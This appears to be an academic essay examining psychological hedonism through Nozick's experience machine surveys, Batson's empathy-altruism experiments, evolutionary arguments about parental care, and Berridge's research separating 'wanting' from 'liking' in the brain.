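In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can give a person any experience by stimulating the brain. You might seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You would choose your experiences two years at a time, and once inside you would think they were really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside.

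Nozick expects us to refuse. He suggests that we want to actually write the novel or make the friend, not just have the experience of doing so, and that we also care what sort of person we are. He then imagines a "result machine", which would produce in the world any result we would have produced ourselves, and finds it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us. Whether this is disturbing seems to depend on the desire. A novelist might not want a machine to write her novel, but the father would be delighted with one that cured his daughter.

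Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine against a different doctrine, hedonism about well-being, which holds that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. To refute hedonism this way, they have to argue from what people want to what is good for them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the most convincing version of the argument is that so many people care about reality for its own sake because it really is good for them. But many people might want something that does them no good. Nozick separated what we desire from what is important when he returned to the machine in 1989. He thought it useful for showing that "we do desire some things in addition to experiences", but added that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it.

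If someone believes that the machine would give her a more pleasant life, but refuses because she wants to write a novel and not merely seem to, then she wants something other than pleasure. Her refusal counts against psychological hedonism even if her desire is unwise and many other people would plug in, because psychological hedonism is a claim about everyone. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, defends hedonism about well-being against the objection from the machine, but treats people's refusals as evidence against psychological hedonism.

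### What people choose in surveys

Most people refuse Nozick's original offer. When Weijers (2013) put it to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, only about 16% said they would plug in. In a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven, summarized in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% accepted a shorter version of the offer. That rose to 53% when the researchers replaced the machine with an "experience pill", which changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. People may object to losing touch with the world, or they may simply be more comfortable with pills than with electrodes.

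In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the offer by asking undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and could now unplug. Versions of the story differed in what they said about the students' real lives, and each went to 24 students. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% wanted to leave the machine when the story gave no details of their real lives, 13% when it said they were really inmates of a maximum security prison, and 50% when it said they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

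De Brigard explains this as a preference for whatever life people have been living, real or not. The groups were very small, and he never put Nozick's own question to similar students for comparison. But the Monaco result is awkward for both hedonists and Nozick, since half the group turned down a life that was real and probably more enjoyable. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, suggests that many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. This would explain why many more students would leave for Monaco than for prison.

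Weijers then tried to write a fairer question, about a stranger called Boris who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one or the other for good. About 55% of students thought the machine would be best for him. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) breaks down the rise from 16%. Removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story added about 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added 12, and splitting his past life between the machine and reality added another 12.

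Rowland objects that people who care about reality might still think Boris should give it up for so much extra enjoyment. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 online participants chose reality for him. We would expect someone who cared only about pleasure to say that it makes no difference. The survey didn't offer that option, but only one of the 73 gave that answer when explaining their choice. The encyclopedia replies that Boris loses no happiness by living in reality here, so it is the sensible choice for anyone who isn't completely certain that only pleasure matters. Both surveys also ask what would be best for Boris, which is not quite the same as asking what the participants themselves want.

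More recently, Weijers asked 140 Americans online whether they themselves should accept a permanent place in a machine, and 42% thought they should. In another version, all of the participant's family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% of 101 people thought they should accept. A hedonist can easily explain the increase, since life outside would be lonely without them. The 58% who said no to the first version are harder to explain, because they were offered a far more enjoyable life, including the company of "enhanced versions" of their favourite people.

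### How hedonists can reply

Some of the people who refuse don't trust the machine. Weijers judged from written explanations that 34% of those who turned down Nozick's offer had rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Someone who refuses for this reason may want only pleasure but doubt that the machine would provide it. Philosophers are no better at accepting the story. According to the encyclopedia, Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* found failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did.

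But some answers that researchers set aside are important here. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". The encyclopedia treats this as a failure to follow instructions, because Nozick tells us not to worry about other people. That is fair if the question is what would be best for the person plugging in, but hedonists who make claims about what people want still have to explain why someone would turn down a life of bliss because her family needs her.

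Status quo bias is harder to assess, because the term describes a pattern of choices with several possible causes. People might overestimate how much they would miss their present lives. They might also dislike taking risks, a factor that De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, mentions alongside the bias. Hedonists can accept both explanations. But if people want to carry on with the lives they have, even when they expect to enjoy them less, the bias is itself a desire for something other than pleasure. Löhr mentions an earlier finding that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it. Others have read this as a sign of bias, and it may be, but these people may instead care about their own families and plans in a way that they don't care about a stranger's.

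Hedonists can also appeal to how people feel while deciding. Buscicchi cites Sober and Wilson's suggestion that the thought of plugging in is unpleasant. A man who imagines abandoning his children for a tank might feel horror, and might refuse just to make the horror stop. The same could be true of the father when he turns down the pill or chooses to grieve for a daughter who is alive and well. Nozick tried to rule this out by asking what a few moments of distress are compared with a lifetime of bliss. But people put off going to the dentist to avoid much smaller discomforts, even when they know they will suffer more later.

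The surveys can't exclude this, so they don't refute psychological hedonism. But this version differs from the familiar view that people put up with discomfort now because they expect more pleasure later. Hedonists usually need that view to explain why people save money or train for marathons, and they would have to say why a minute of horror should outweigh decades of expected bliss. They must also show that the man refuses in order to escape the horror, when he may feel it only because he doesn't want to leave his children. One test is whether he would take a drug that let him think about the tank calmly. If he wants only to stop feeling horrified, he should take it. If he turns it down because he might then climb into the tank and leave his children, he wants more than relief.

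## Do people help others for the others' sake?

Psychologists can partly test some hedonists' claim that people refuse the experience machine to escape a moment's horror. Nobody can build the machine, but researchers can show people someone in trouble, give them an easy way to stop feeling bad about it, and see whether they help anyway.

Helping is the best-studied test of hedonism and egoism because a single intrinsic desire for another person's good would refute both. Researchers most wanted to test an old explanation, that people help others to relieve their own distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* retell John Aubrey's story that Thomas Hobbes, when asked why he had given alms to a beggar, replied that the gift relieved his own distress as well as the beggar's. He may have been right about himself, but nobody could have found out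 by watching him, because the gift relieved both men whatever his motive.

### Telling an end from a means

The social psychologist Daniel Batson spent several decades on this question. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, explain his method with a story about two colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly very attentive to Frank, who is rich. She might like him, or she might want him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Frank can now be fairly sure that she wanted the concert, because she chose to go without him once she could.

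To apply this to helping, researchers pick a benefit that helpers might be seeking, such as freedom from guilt, and give some people a way to get it without helping. If those people stop helping, the benefit was probably their goal. If they still help, it probably wasn't, although they might be seeking a different one.

Batson's "empathy-altruism hypothesis" is that empathy produces an intrinsic desire for another person's need to end, though he never claimed that all helping is altruistic. By empathy he means feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards someone in need, which he contrasts with "personal distress", such as feeling alarmed or upset oneself. Many studies have found that people who feel more empathy help more. But egoists can accept this, because sympathy for someone who is suffering is usually unpleasant, and people might help to end that unpleasant feeling.

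### Elaine and the electric shocks

In the best-known of these experiments, which Batson and colleagues published in 1981, students watched a woman called Elaine doing a task while she received electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was an actor and the film was a recording, but the students thought they were watching her live on closed-circuit television. She acted very uncomfortable during the shocks, and after her second trial she explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to even mild ones. The assistant suggested that the student watching might be willing to take her place, and the experimenter then asked the student directly.

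The researchers varied how easily students could leave and how much empathy they were likely to feel for Elaine. Some students knew that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more trials, while others knew they could leave. Because people tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them, the researchers also gave each student a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, that showed values and interests either very like the student's own or very different.

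If students want only to stop feeling bad, leaving works as well as taking the shocks and hurts less, so fewer should help when they can leave. But if empathy makes them want Elaine's suffering to stop, leaving is no use to them. These are the shares who offered to take her place:

| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 18% | 91% |
| Difficult escape | 64% | 82% |

Students with little empathy behaved as Hobbes would have predicted, and mostly left when they could. Most of those with high empathy offered to help, whether they could leave (91%) or not (82%). Each group had only eleven students, so that difference is one student. But Batson and Shaw report that more than half a dozen experiments with this design consistently fitted the altruistic prediction.

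An experiment from 1983 was an exception. The researchers told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even students who reported considerable empathy tended to leave if they could. This is compatible with altruism, since people can want something for its own sake and still want more strongly to avoid pain. But it suggests that an altruistic desire for a stranger's good may be fairly weak.

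A hedonist can object that leaving the room might not end the distress. Few people who abandoned a friend in pain would expect to forget about it soon afterwards. If students with high empathy expected to go on thinking about Elaine, then helping was their only way to get relief in both conditions, and the results don't distinguish hedonism from altruism. This is Sober's objection to Butler again, with an expectation of relief coming before the desire to help.

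According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, revised in March 2025, Stocks and colleagues tested this objection in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could get the sufferer out of their minds. They found that empathy still went with helping when people thought this would be fairly easy. This is good evidence against the objection, provided that people believed what the researchers led them to expect.

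### Blame, guilt and pride

Perhaps people help because they fear what others will think of them. In 1986 Fultz, Batson and colleagues gave students notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student who wanted a friend. To vary empathy, they asked some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to focus objectively on how she got her message across. The students then had an unexpected chance to befriend her by joining a study of long-term relationships.

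In one condition, the experimenter and Janet would both know if a student refused. In the other, the researchers used sealed envelopes and anonymous questionnaires, and told students that if they refused, Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. Students with high empathy offered her more time than other students, even when nobody would know if they refused. So fear of blame doesn't explain why empathy increased helping here.

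Guilt is harder to remove from an experiment because people can feel it in private, so Batson's group tried giving people excuses not to help. In a 1988 study, students deciding whether to help a young woman could see how seven earlier students had responded. When five of the seven had refused, students with low empathy were more likely to refuse as well, but those with high empathy were not.

In another of the 1988 studies, students who volunteered to take someone else's shocks first had to pass a qualifying test. Some were told that most people passed, and others that most people failed. A student who only wanted a clear conscience could volunteer, make little effort on the supposedly hard test, and blame the test for failing. Students with low empathy did worse when they thought the test was hard, which suggests that some of them did this. Students with high empathy did better. The hard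 test gave students a way to avoid guilt about not helping, but the experiment doesn't rule out every kind of guilt, since a very scrupulous person might feel guilty about not trying.

If people help to feel proud of themselves, they should be disappointed when someone else solves the problem first. In a third study, students expected to be able to save a person from shocks without giving anything up. Some then learned that they would not get to help, and some learned that the person had escaped the shocks by chance. Among students with high empathy, mood improved more when the person escaped, whether or not the student had helped.

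Batson's group also looked for signs of what helpers were thinking about. People are slower to name the colour a word is printed in if they are already thinking about its meaning. Among students with high empathy, those who helped tended to be slower with words about the victim's situation, such as "loss" and "adopt", but not with words such as "proud" or "guilt". This evidence is weaker because people's thoughts need not reveal their ultimate aims, as with the plumber who works only for money but thinks about pipes.

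### Shared joy and sadness

These results don't rule out a more attractive form of hedonism, in which people help because they look forward to sharing the other person's joy. Someone with this motive would not care who helped, as long as they saw the other person happy. K. D. Smith and colleagues tested this in 1989 by telling only some people that they would find out whether their help had worked. They set aside their planned comparison, which favoured altruism, because a check on the experiment had failed. A different analysis of the same data favoured shared joy.

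Batson and colleagues then let students choose between hearing a second interview with a person in need and one with somebody else. The students first learned that the person in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of being much better by then. If empathy made students want to share the person's joy, more of them should have chosen that person as the chance of improvement rose. In two experiments, students with high empathy were more interested than the others in hearing from the person again, but their interest did not rise with the chance of improvement. Hedonists could still say that these students wanted to stop worrying, though when the chance of improvement was only 20%, someone who wanted only to feel better would have good reason to avoid an interview that would probably be depressing.

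Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. If so, people should lose interest in helping when they know something else is about to improve their mood. Schaller and Cialdini reported some support for this in 1988, but admitted it was weak. In two experiments the following year, Batson's group found that people with high empathy still helped when they expected to feel better anyway. Batson and Shaw conclude that the sadness explanation is probably wrong, but add that "we may be the ones who are wrong".

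### Are the helper and the helped one person?

*Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, 1997) suggested that people help those they are close to because they see part of themselves in the other person. In the first of its three studies, 90 students each described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose among seven increasingly demanding options, from doing nothing, to providing an apartment guide, to offering a place to stay. To measure this sense of "oneness", the researchers asked the students to pick a pair of overlapping circles to represent the relationship, and to rate how readily they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person. In all three studies, empathy no longer predicted helping once the researchers took oneness into account.

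Batson and colleagues replied in the same year that these studies had methodological problems. In two experiments designed to avoid them, they found that empathy clearly did contribute to helping. But even if oneness explained all the helping, egoism would not obviously follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sophia, who at 30 puts aside money for herself at 70. She is looking after her own interests because the older woman will literally be her. Helping someone else would be self-interested in this way only if the helper believed that the two were literally one person, a belief that neither the circles nor the word "we" measures. May observes that anyone who held this belief would be deluded.

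Cialdini and colleagues do not think people are this confused. They describe the merger as "conceptual, not physical", and would not expect anyone to feel the pain of another person's stubbed toe. But then the father may feel that his daughter is part of him while knowing that she is the one who is ill, and he still wants her to recover. Cialdini and colleagues also argue that helping relatives can be selfish because relatives share our genes. Shared genes may explain why people came to want to help their relatives, but that doesn't show that the desire is about genes.

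Their criticism of Batson's strategy is more persuasive. He excluded selfish motives one at a time and in different situations, but people might have different selfish motives on different occasions. Guilt might explain why students helped Elaine, and something else might explain why they still helped when Batson gave them an excuse not to. Batson answered in 2011 that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for all the results. This is probably too confident, but a combined explanation has to assume that people in each experiment happened to want whichever benefit the researchers had failed to remove, which becomes less plausible as the experiments accumulate.

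### What the experiments leave open

Many of these experiments were small, and psychologists have since learned that many well-known findings from small studies do not replicate. Reassuringly, McAuliffe and colleagues found results "unambiguously supportive" of the link between empathy and helping in a preregistered 2018 online study of 680 people. A meta-analysis by Eisenberg and Miller (1987) also found that the two go together. But egoists accept this link too. The case for altruism depends on whether the link holds when people have an easier way to get what they might selfishly want, and most of the evidence for that still comes from the older, smaller experiments.

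McAuliffe and colleagues also found that asking people to imagine how someone feels may do little or nothing to increase empathy, while asking them to stay objective seems to reduce it. The experiment with Janet may therefore have compared ordinary sympathy with suppressed sympathy, but it only needed one group to feel more empathy than the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that Batson's work has seriously damaged two egoistic hypotheses, fear of social punishment and the wish to escape distress, at least for situations like those he studied. It adds that the evidence appears to count against the other selfish motives he tested, though some researchers disagree. But it points out that sealed envelopes would not hide a participant's choice from God. Someone who believes that God punishes people for ignoring those they feel sorry for would have a selfish reason to help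 in every condition. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the experiments with atheists. If those with high empathy still helped Elaine when they could leave, fear of God would not explain their behavior.

Several other explanations are neither egoistic nor altruistic. People might help because they want to uphold a principle such as fairness or comply with a norm of their culture. The encyclopedia concludes that Batson has not yet shown that altruism exists, because none of his experiments were designed to exclude these motives. This is right, but it does not support hedonism, because anyone who wants to keep a promise or obey a norm for its own sake wants something other than pleasure.

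Some helping may not come from any intrinsic desire. Gęsiarz and Crockett suggested in 2015 that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping has benefited them before, or from innate dispositions that benefited their ancestors. According to the encyclopedia, egoism would then be false. This is right if egoism is the claim that all behaviour comes from self-interested desires. But if egoism is only a claim about what people intrinsically desire, as defined so far, then helping without any such desire is not a counterexample.

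### Would natural selection produce hedonist parents?

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson offer a different kind of argument in *Unto Others* (1998). They begin by separating two meanings of "altruism". Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers an organism's own fitness and raises another's, so even a plant can be altruistic. Parental care usually isn't altruistic in this sense, because it helps pass on the parent's own genes. But a parent may still want a child to do well for the child's own sake, which is altruism in the psychological sense.

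Children need a great deal of care, so natural selection presumably favoured parents who wanted to provide it. It could have done this by giving parents an intrinsic desire for their children's welfare, perhaps alongside desires for their own pleasure. Or it could have produced parents who ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain, but who feel good when their children do well and bad when they don't. Sober and Wilson compare these designs in three ways:

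- **Availability.** Selection can only favour a trait that some ancestors already had. Both designs need only beliefs and desires, so one was probably as available as the other.
- **Energetic cost.** The designs differ in what the desires are about, and it should take no more energy to want a child to eat than to want to eat oneself.
- **Reliability.** The hedonist parent's care depends on a link between the child's welfare and the parent's own feelings, and this link can fail.

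They conclude that altruistic parents would have cared for their children more reliably without needing more resources, and so were more likely to evolve. Garson considers this strong but not decisive evidence against inferential hedonism.

Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, replies by describing how a hedonist parent might reason. In one version, the child's trouble makes the parent feel bad, and she helps in order to stop the feeling. Sober and Wilson object that trouble might not always produce distress, and that the distress would have to be strong enough to outweigh the pleasures of ice cream or a massage. Stich answers that natural selection has often relied on this kind of link. We could have had an intrinsic desire to protect ourselves whenever we believed we were in danger, but instead we have fear, which evolved even though the belief must sometimes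 fail to produce it.

In the other version, the parent feels nothing yet but expects to feel bad later if she doesn't help. Her care then depends on that expectation, and an exhausted parent with a screaming baby might start to doubt that looking after it will make her much happier. Garson reports that Stich answers that the belief might be so fixed that no evidence could shake it. A hedonist parent with such a belief would be as reliable as an altruist, so selection for reliability would favour neither.

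Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson's argument from Stich's criticism in 2011, and has since argued that altruism could also have evolved because it is more efficient. A parent who simply wants to help doesn't have to work out whether helping will benefit them, which saves time and attention. If he is right, the two designs differ in efficiency after all. But a hedonist parent with a fixed belief that neglecting the child will be painful for them would also have very little to work out.

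Garson replies that Stich has reduced the difference in reliability but hasn't removed it. The altruist parent needs only one desire, whereas the hedonist parent needs a desire for pleasure, a fixed belief and a further desire that results from them, so more can go wrong. For example, a mutation might prevent the belief from developing. Even a tiny difference in fitness can matter over many generations.

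This reply is less convincing than it looks. Altruistic parents also want pleasure, so both designs include that desire. The altruistic design adds a desire for the child's welfare and the other adds a belief, and a mutation could prevent either from developing. A better reply might be that the belief has to be very specific. A parent who is certain that neglect will make her miserable could still decide to drink until she stopped caring. To be as reliable as an altruist, she must also be unable to believe that anything except helping would bring relief.

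A belief like that would also defeat Batson's method, because people who had it would help even when they could easily leave. But natural selection is much more likely to have given parents such a belief about their own children than to have given students one about Elaine, a stranger. To explain why the students helped her, a hedonist would have to suppose that people hold this belief about anyone they feel sorry for.

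## Wanting without liking: the evidence from the brain

Hedonists can answer Batson, and Sober and Wilson, by supposing that every desire depends on an expectation of pleasure or relief. This is hard to test just by watching what people do. Neuroscientists can instead raise or lower an animal's motivation to get something, and then check whether the animal enjoys it any more or less. The psychologist Kent Berridge has worked this way since the 1980s, and has concluded that the brain produces motivation and pleasure through different mechanisms, so either can change without the other.

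### Measuring "liking" and "wanting"

A rat's face gives some indication of whether it enjoys its food. Newborn babies relax their faces and lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and grimace at something bitter. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, describe similar reactions in apes, monkeys, rats and mice. A rat that tastes sugar sticks out its tongue rhythmically and licks the sides of its mouth. If the taste is bitter, it gapes and shakes its head. Researchers usually run the solution into the rat's mouth through a thin tube, so the rat doesn't have to do anything to get it. They then count these movements on slow-motion video.

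These movements change as we would expect pleasure to. They depend on whether the animal is hungry or full, and a rat that once fell ill after a sweet drink will later gape at the same drink. This suggests that the movements are more than reflexes, even though the brainstem contains their basic circuitry. Berridge calls such reactions "liking", in quotation marks, and distinguishes them from conscious pleasure.

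"Wanting" is the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue for it. Researchers measure it by how eagerly an animal approaches, how hard it will work, what obstacles it will cross and how strongly it reacts to cues. For example, if a metal lever always appears just before sugar, a rat may start to nibble the lever.

In people, too, these processes can apparently happen without a matching feeling. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment in which thirsty people saw pictures of faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those who saw neutral ones, and would pay more for it. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither happy nor angry faces changed the mood people reported.

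"Wanting" depends on a large network in which neurons in the midbrain release dopamine into areas such as the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the front half of the brain. "Liking" depends on much smaller "hotspots" within some of the same areas, which respond to the brain's natural opioids, chemicals similar to morphine. A tiny injection of an opioid drug into the hotspot of the nucleus accumbens can raise "liking" reactions to sugar by more than 200%. Injecting the same drug into a nearby "coldspot" can halve them. Berridge and Robinson describe the "wanting" systems as large and robust and the "liking" systems as small and fragile in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*.

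### Less dopamine and more dopamine

In the 1980s most researchers, including Berridge, believed that dopamine produced pleasure. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall Berridge's surprise when drugs that block dopamine left rats' "liking" reactions to sugar unchanged. He and his colleagues then used a toxin to remove 98–99% of the dopamine from the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring striatum. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, and would have starved without tube feeding. But when sugar water ran into their mouths, they showed as much "liking" as normal rats. Their reactions could also still change. The rats learned to gape at a sweet taste after it had made them ill, and a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their "liking" of a different taste.

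Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine gives rewards their motivational pull, and does not produce the pleasure of rewards or learning about them. Other researchers think it governs effort. According to *Putting desire on a budget*, changing dopamine affects how hard an animal will work for a food it prefers, but not which food it prefers when both are free. If so, the rats without dopamine might still have preferred sugar, but been unable to make the effort to get it.

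The results from these rats don't count against hedonism on either reading, because a hedonist can accept that someone might not want an available pleasure. An increase in "wanting" with no increase in "liking" would be more of a problem.

Susana Peciña and colleagues found that mice with a mutation that raises dopamine levels ran more eagerly towards a sweet reward, but their faces showed no more "liking" when they tasted it. The review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* lists several other experiments in which extra dopamine made animals eat more or work harder for food, and concludes that changing dopamine does not reliably change "liking".

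Still, these mice might have worked harder because they expected more pleasure, even though they didn't get it. An experiment by Cindy Wyvell, described in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2013), makes this less likely. On some days her rats learned to press a lever for sugar, and on other days they heard a sound whenever free sugar arrived. Wyvell then injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into some of the rats' brains and let all the rats press the lever with no sugar available. In silence, the amphetamine group pressed no more than the other group. When the sound came on, both groups pressed more, but the amphetamine group pressed over four times as often as in silence, and over 50% more than the other group. The extra pressing stopped when the sound stopped.

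If amphetamine had made the rats expect more pleasure from sugar, they should have pressed more in silence too. A hedonist could reply that the sound reminded them of the taste and the drug made this thought more exciting. But a hedonist who says this seems to concede that the drug changed how strongly the thought moved the rats rather than how much pleasure they expected.

### Wanting a cue for something disgusting

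In Wyvell's experiment the sugar had always been pleasant, so dopamine may only amplify desire for remembered pleasures. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with a taste that the rats had always found disgusting. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, Berridge's co-author on addiction.) Whenever one lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the 12 rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

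One night the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of salt, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day the salt lever slid out again, but no salt water followed. The rats went straight to the lever and were sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day, while their interest in the other two levers did not increase. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, they partly resumed avoiding the salt lever.

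An estimate of value that came only from experience could not have changed so fast. Every earlier appearance of the lever had led to something nasty, and the rats had not yet tasted salt in their new condition. Robinson and Berridge use a formula that combines what an animal has learned with its present state:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

Here $\tilde V(s_t)$ is how much the animal "wants" the cue now, $r_t$ is the value it has learned to associate with the cue, and $\kappa$ is the current state of the brain's motivational system. The last term is the discounted value of whatever comes next, which we can ignore here. When the rats are in the state they were trained in, $\kappa = 1$, so $\log \kappa = 0$ and they respond to the learned value, say −2. If a lack of salt raises $\log \kappa$ to 5, the total rises to 3 and the lever becomes attractive, although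 $r_t$ is still −2.

The formula describes the reversal but doesn't fully explain it, since $\kappa$ has to rise for salt and not for sugar. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the lever reminded the rats of the taste of salt, and that their brains re-evaluated that taste according to what their bodies needed. Dopamine's role is uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect rats' appetite for salt.

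Berridge (2023), in *Separating desire from prediction of outcome value*, argues that desire can separate completely from learned predictions, and that an animal can even desire an outcome it remembers as bad and predicts will be bad. The salt rats certainly had bad memories of the salt, but it is less clear that they predicted it would be bad. Over 80% of them showed "liking" reactions to the lever before they had tasted any salt that day, and they did "like" the salt when it came. A hedonist could say that they expected to enjoy it, and were right. So the experiment is strong evidence against the view that animals want only what has pleased them before, but it isn't an example of wanting without liking.

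### Rats that seek out electric shocks

*The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) describes an experiment in which the outcome stayed unpleasant. The researchers used a laser to activate neurons they had made sensitive to light in the central amygdala, which helps to give things their emotional significance. An electrified rod stuck out of the chamber wall, and the laser came on whenever a rat was within two centimetres of it. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then kept away, often after kicking bedding at it, as rats do with a threat.

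The other rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock as the control rats did, but soon came back to hover over the rod, and most chewed it. When the researchers put a large block in the way, these rats climbed over it about five times in 15 minutes. They also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks.

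The laser's own attraction can't fully explain why the rats put up with the shocks. If they did so just because the laser felt good, we would expect them to seek out anything that came with it, but they showed no special interest in a wooden block or in a similar rod that gave no shocks. *Wanting what hurts* (Nguyen and Berridge, 2025) also tested this explanation by letting rats switch on the laser themselves with no rod present. About 60% did so, some at very high rates, while the others made no effort to get it. Yet in one group, the rats that wouldn't work for the laser still took an average of 14.5 shocks a session, compared with 16.9 for those that would and fewer than two for control rats. Only seven rats in this group ignored the laser, so its attraction may well have added something.

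It is harder to rule out that the laser made the shocks enjoyable. The rats' flinching suggests that it didn't, but this is a reflex, and researchers have no measure of "liking" for shocks as good as the one they have for tastes. The rats' behaviour without the laser is more informative. When Nguyen and Berridge switched it off for a day, the rats' contacts with the rod fell to less than a quarter of their previous level, then rose again when the laser was switched back on. So it seems the rats were attracted to the rod only, or mainly, during the stimulation and had not come to think of it as a good thing.

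### Brain stimulation and dopamine medication in people

From the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients' brains and gave some of them a button to stimulate themselves. Some pressed it almost continually. According to a later rereading, Heath's patients showed little sign of enjoyment and mostly felt an urge to press the button again, as did a similar patient whom Portenoy and colleagues described in 1986. Many people had concluded from Heath's work that he had found the brain's "pleasure centre". The philosopher Peter Carruthers summarizes the rereading in *Liking versus Wanting*, an online draft that refers readers to Holton and Berridge for its main argument.

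This would fit the evidence from rats, but it relies on old descriptions of very few people. Heath himself wrote that his patients felt pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach are suitably cautious when they write that such electrodes "may not generate pleasure after all".

Better evidence comes from people with Parkinson's disease, who gradually lose the neurons that make dopamine. They often become apathetic, but they rate the pleasantness of sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do. Similarly, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports that lowering dopamine in volunteers reduced how much they wanted more of a food or drug, but not how much they liked it.

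Medication can push patients too far the other way. Up to 45% of those who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, and some begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. Others crave L-dopa, the standard medication, and visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. These patients don't necessarily like L-dopa any more than other patients do. In one brain-imaging study, those in whom it released more dopamine reported wanting it more compulsively, but they didn't report liking it more. Their craving can be at least as strong right after a dose as when the drug is wearing off, so it is hard to explain as a wish to avoid withdrawal.

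Garson considers these patients a problem for inferential hedonism, since some seem to want more medication while recognizing that they don't greatly enjoy it. But they may still enjoy it a little, and those who gamble presumably expect to enjoy winning.

### Addiction

Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that addiction is largely a disorder of "wanting". In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to the drug and to anything associated with it. This "sensitization" can last for years and increases "wanting" without increasing "liking". It could explain why people relapse long after withdrawal ends, and why their cravings come in bursts. For example, flight attendants who smoke tend not to crave a cigarette until a long flight is nearly over.

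Robinson and Berridge find little evidence that addicts usually come to enjoy a drug less as they take more of it, although people often assume this. Their theory doesn't require enjoyment to decline either. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol problem came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it "remained high and stable". This shows that desire can grow without any growth in pleasure, but these drinkers still enjoyed alcohol.

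Some experiments with very low doses of drugs come closer to desire without pleasure. In one, cocaine users could press one button for an infusion of cocaine and another for salt water. The dose was so small that it had no detectable effect on their hearts or feelings, and they said both buttons gave them nothing. They often insisted they were trying the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine they believed was a placebo, but would not work for a real placebo.

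This experiment helps critics of hedonism less than it seems to. The cocaine users didn't expect any pleasure from their choice, but they also didn't know they were making a choice, so it is doubtful that they desired the cocaine. It is also unclear whether pleasure was absent. Robinson and Berridge present the experiment as a case of "wanting" without conscious pleasure, but Berridge and Kringelbach cite it as evidence that "liking" can be unconscious. Hedonists who accept unconscious pleasures could claim that the users were pursuing one.

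Habit alone can't explain addiction, although some researchers think addiction is mostly habit. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie was once telling a visitor that eating an apple was an excellent way to avoid smoking, when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. If all addicts acted like this, we could learn nothing about their desires from their behaviour. But Guthrie lit his cigarette because his attention was elsewhere, whereas addicts are often most at risk of using a drug when they are thinking about it. They also have to find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a price, and they can't do all of this out of habit.

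### Does the evidence refute hedonism?

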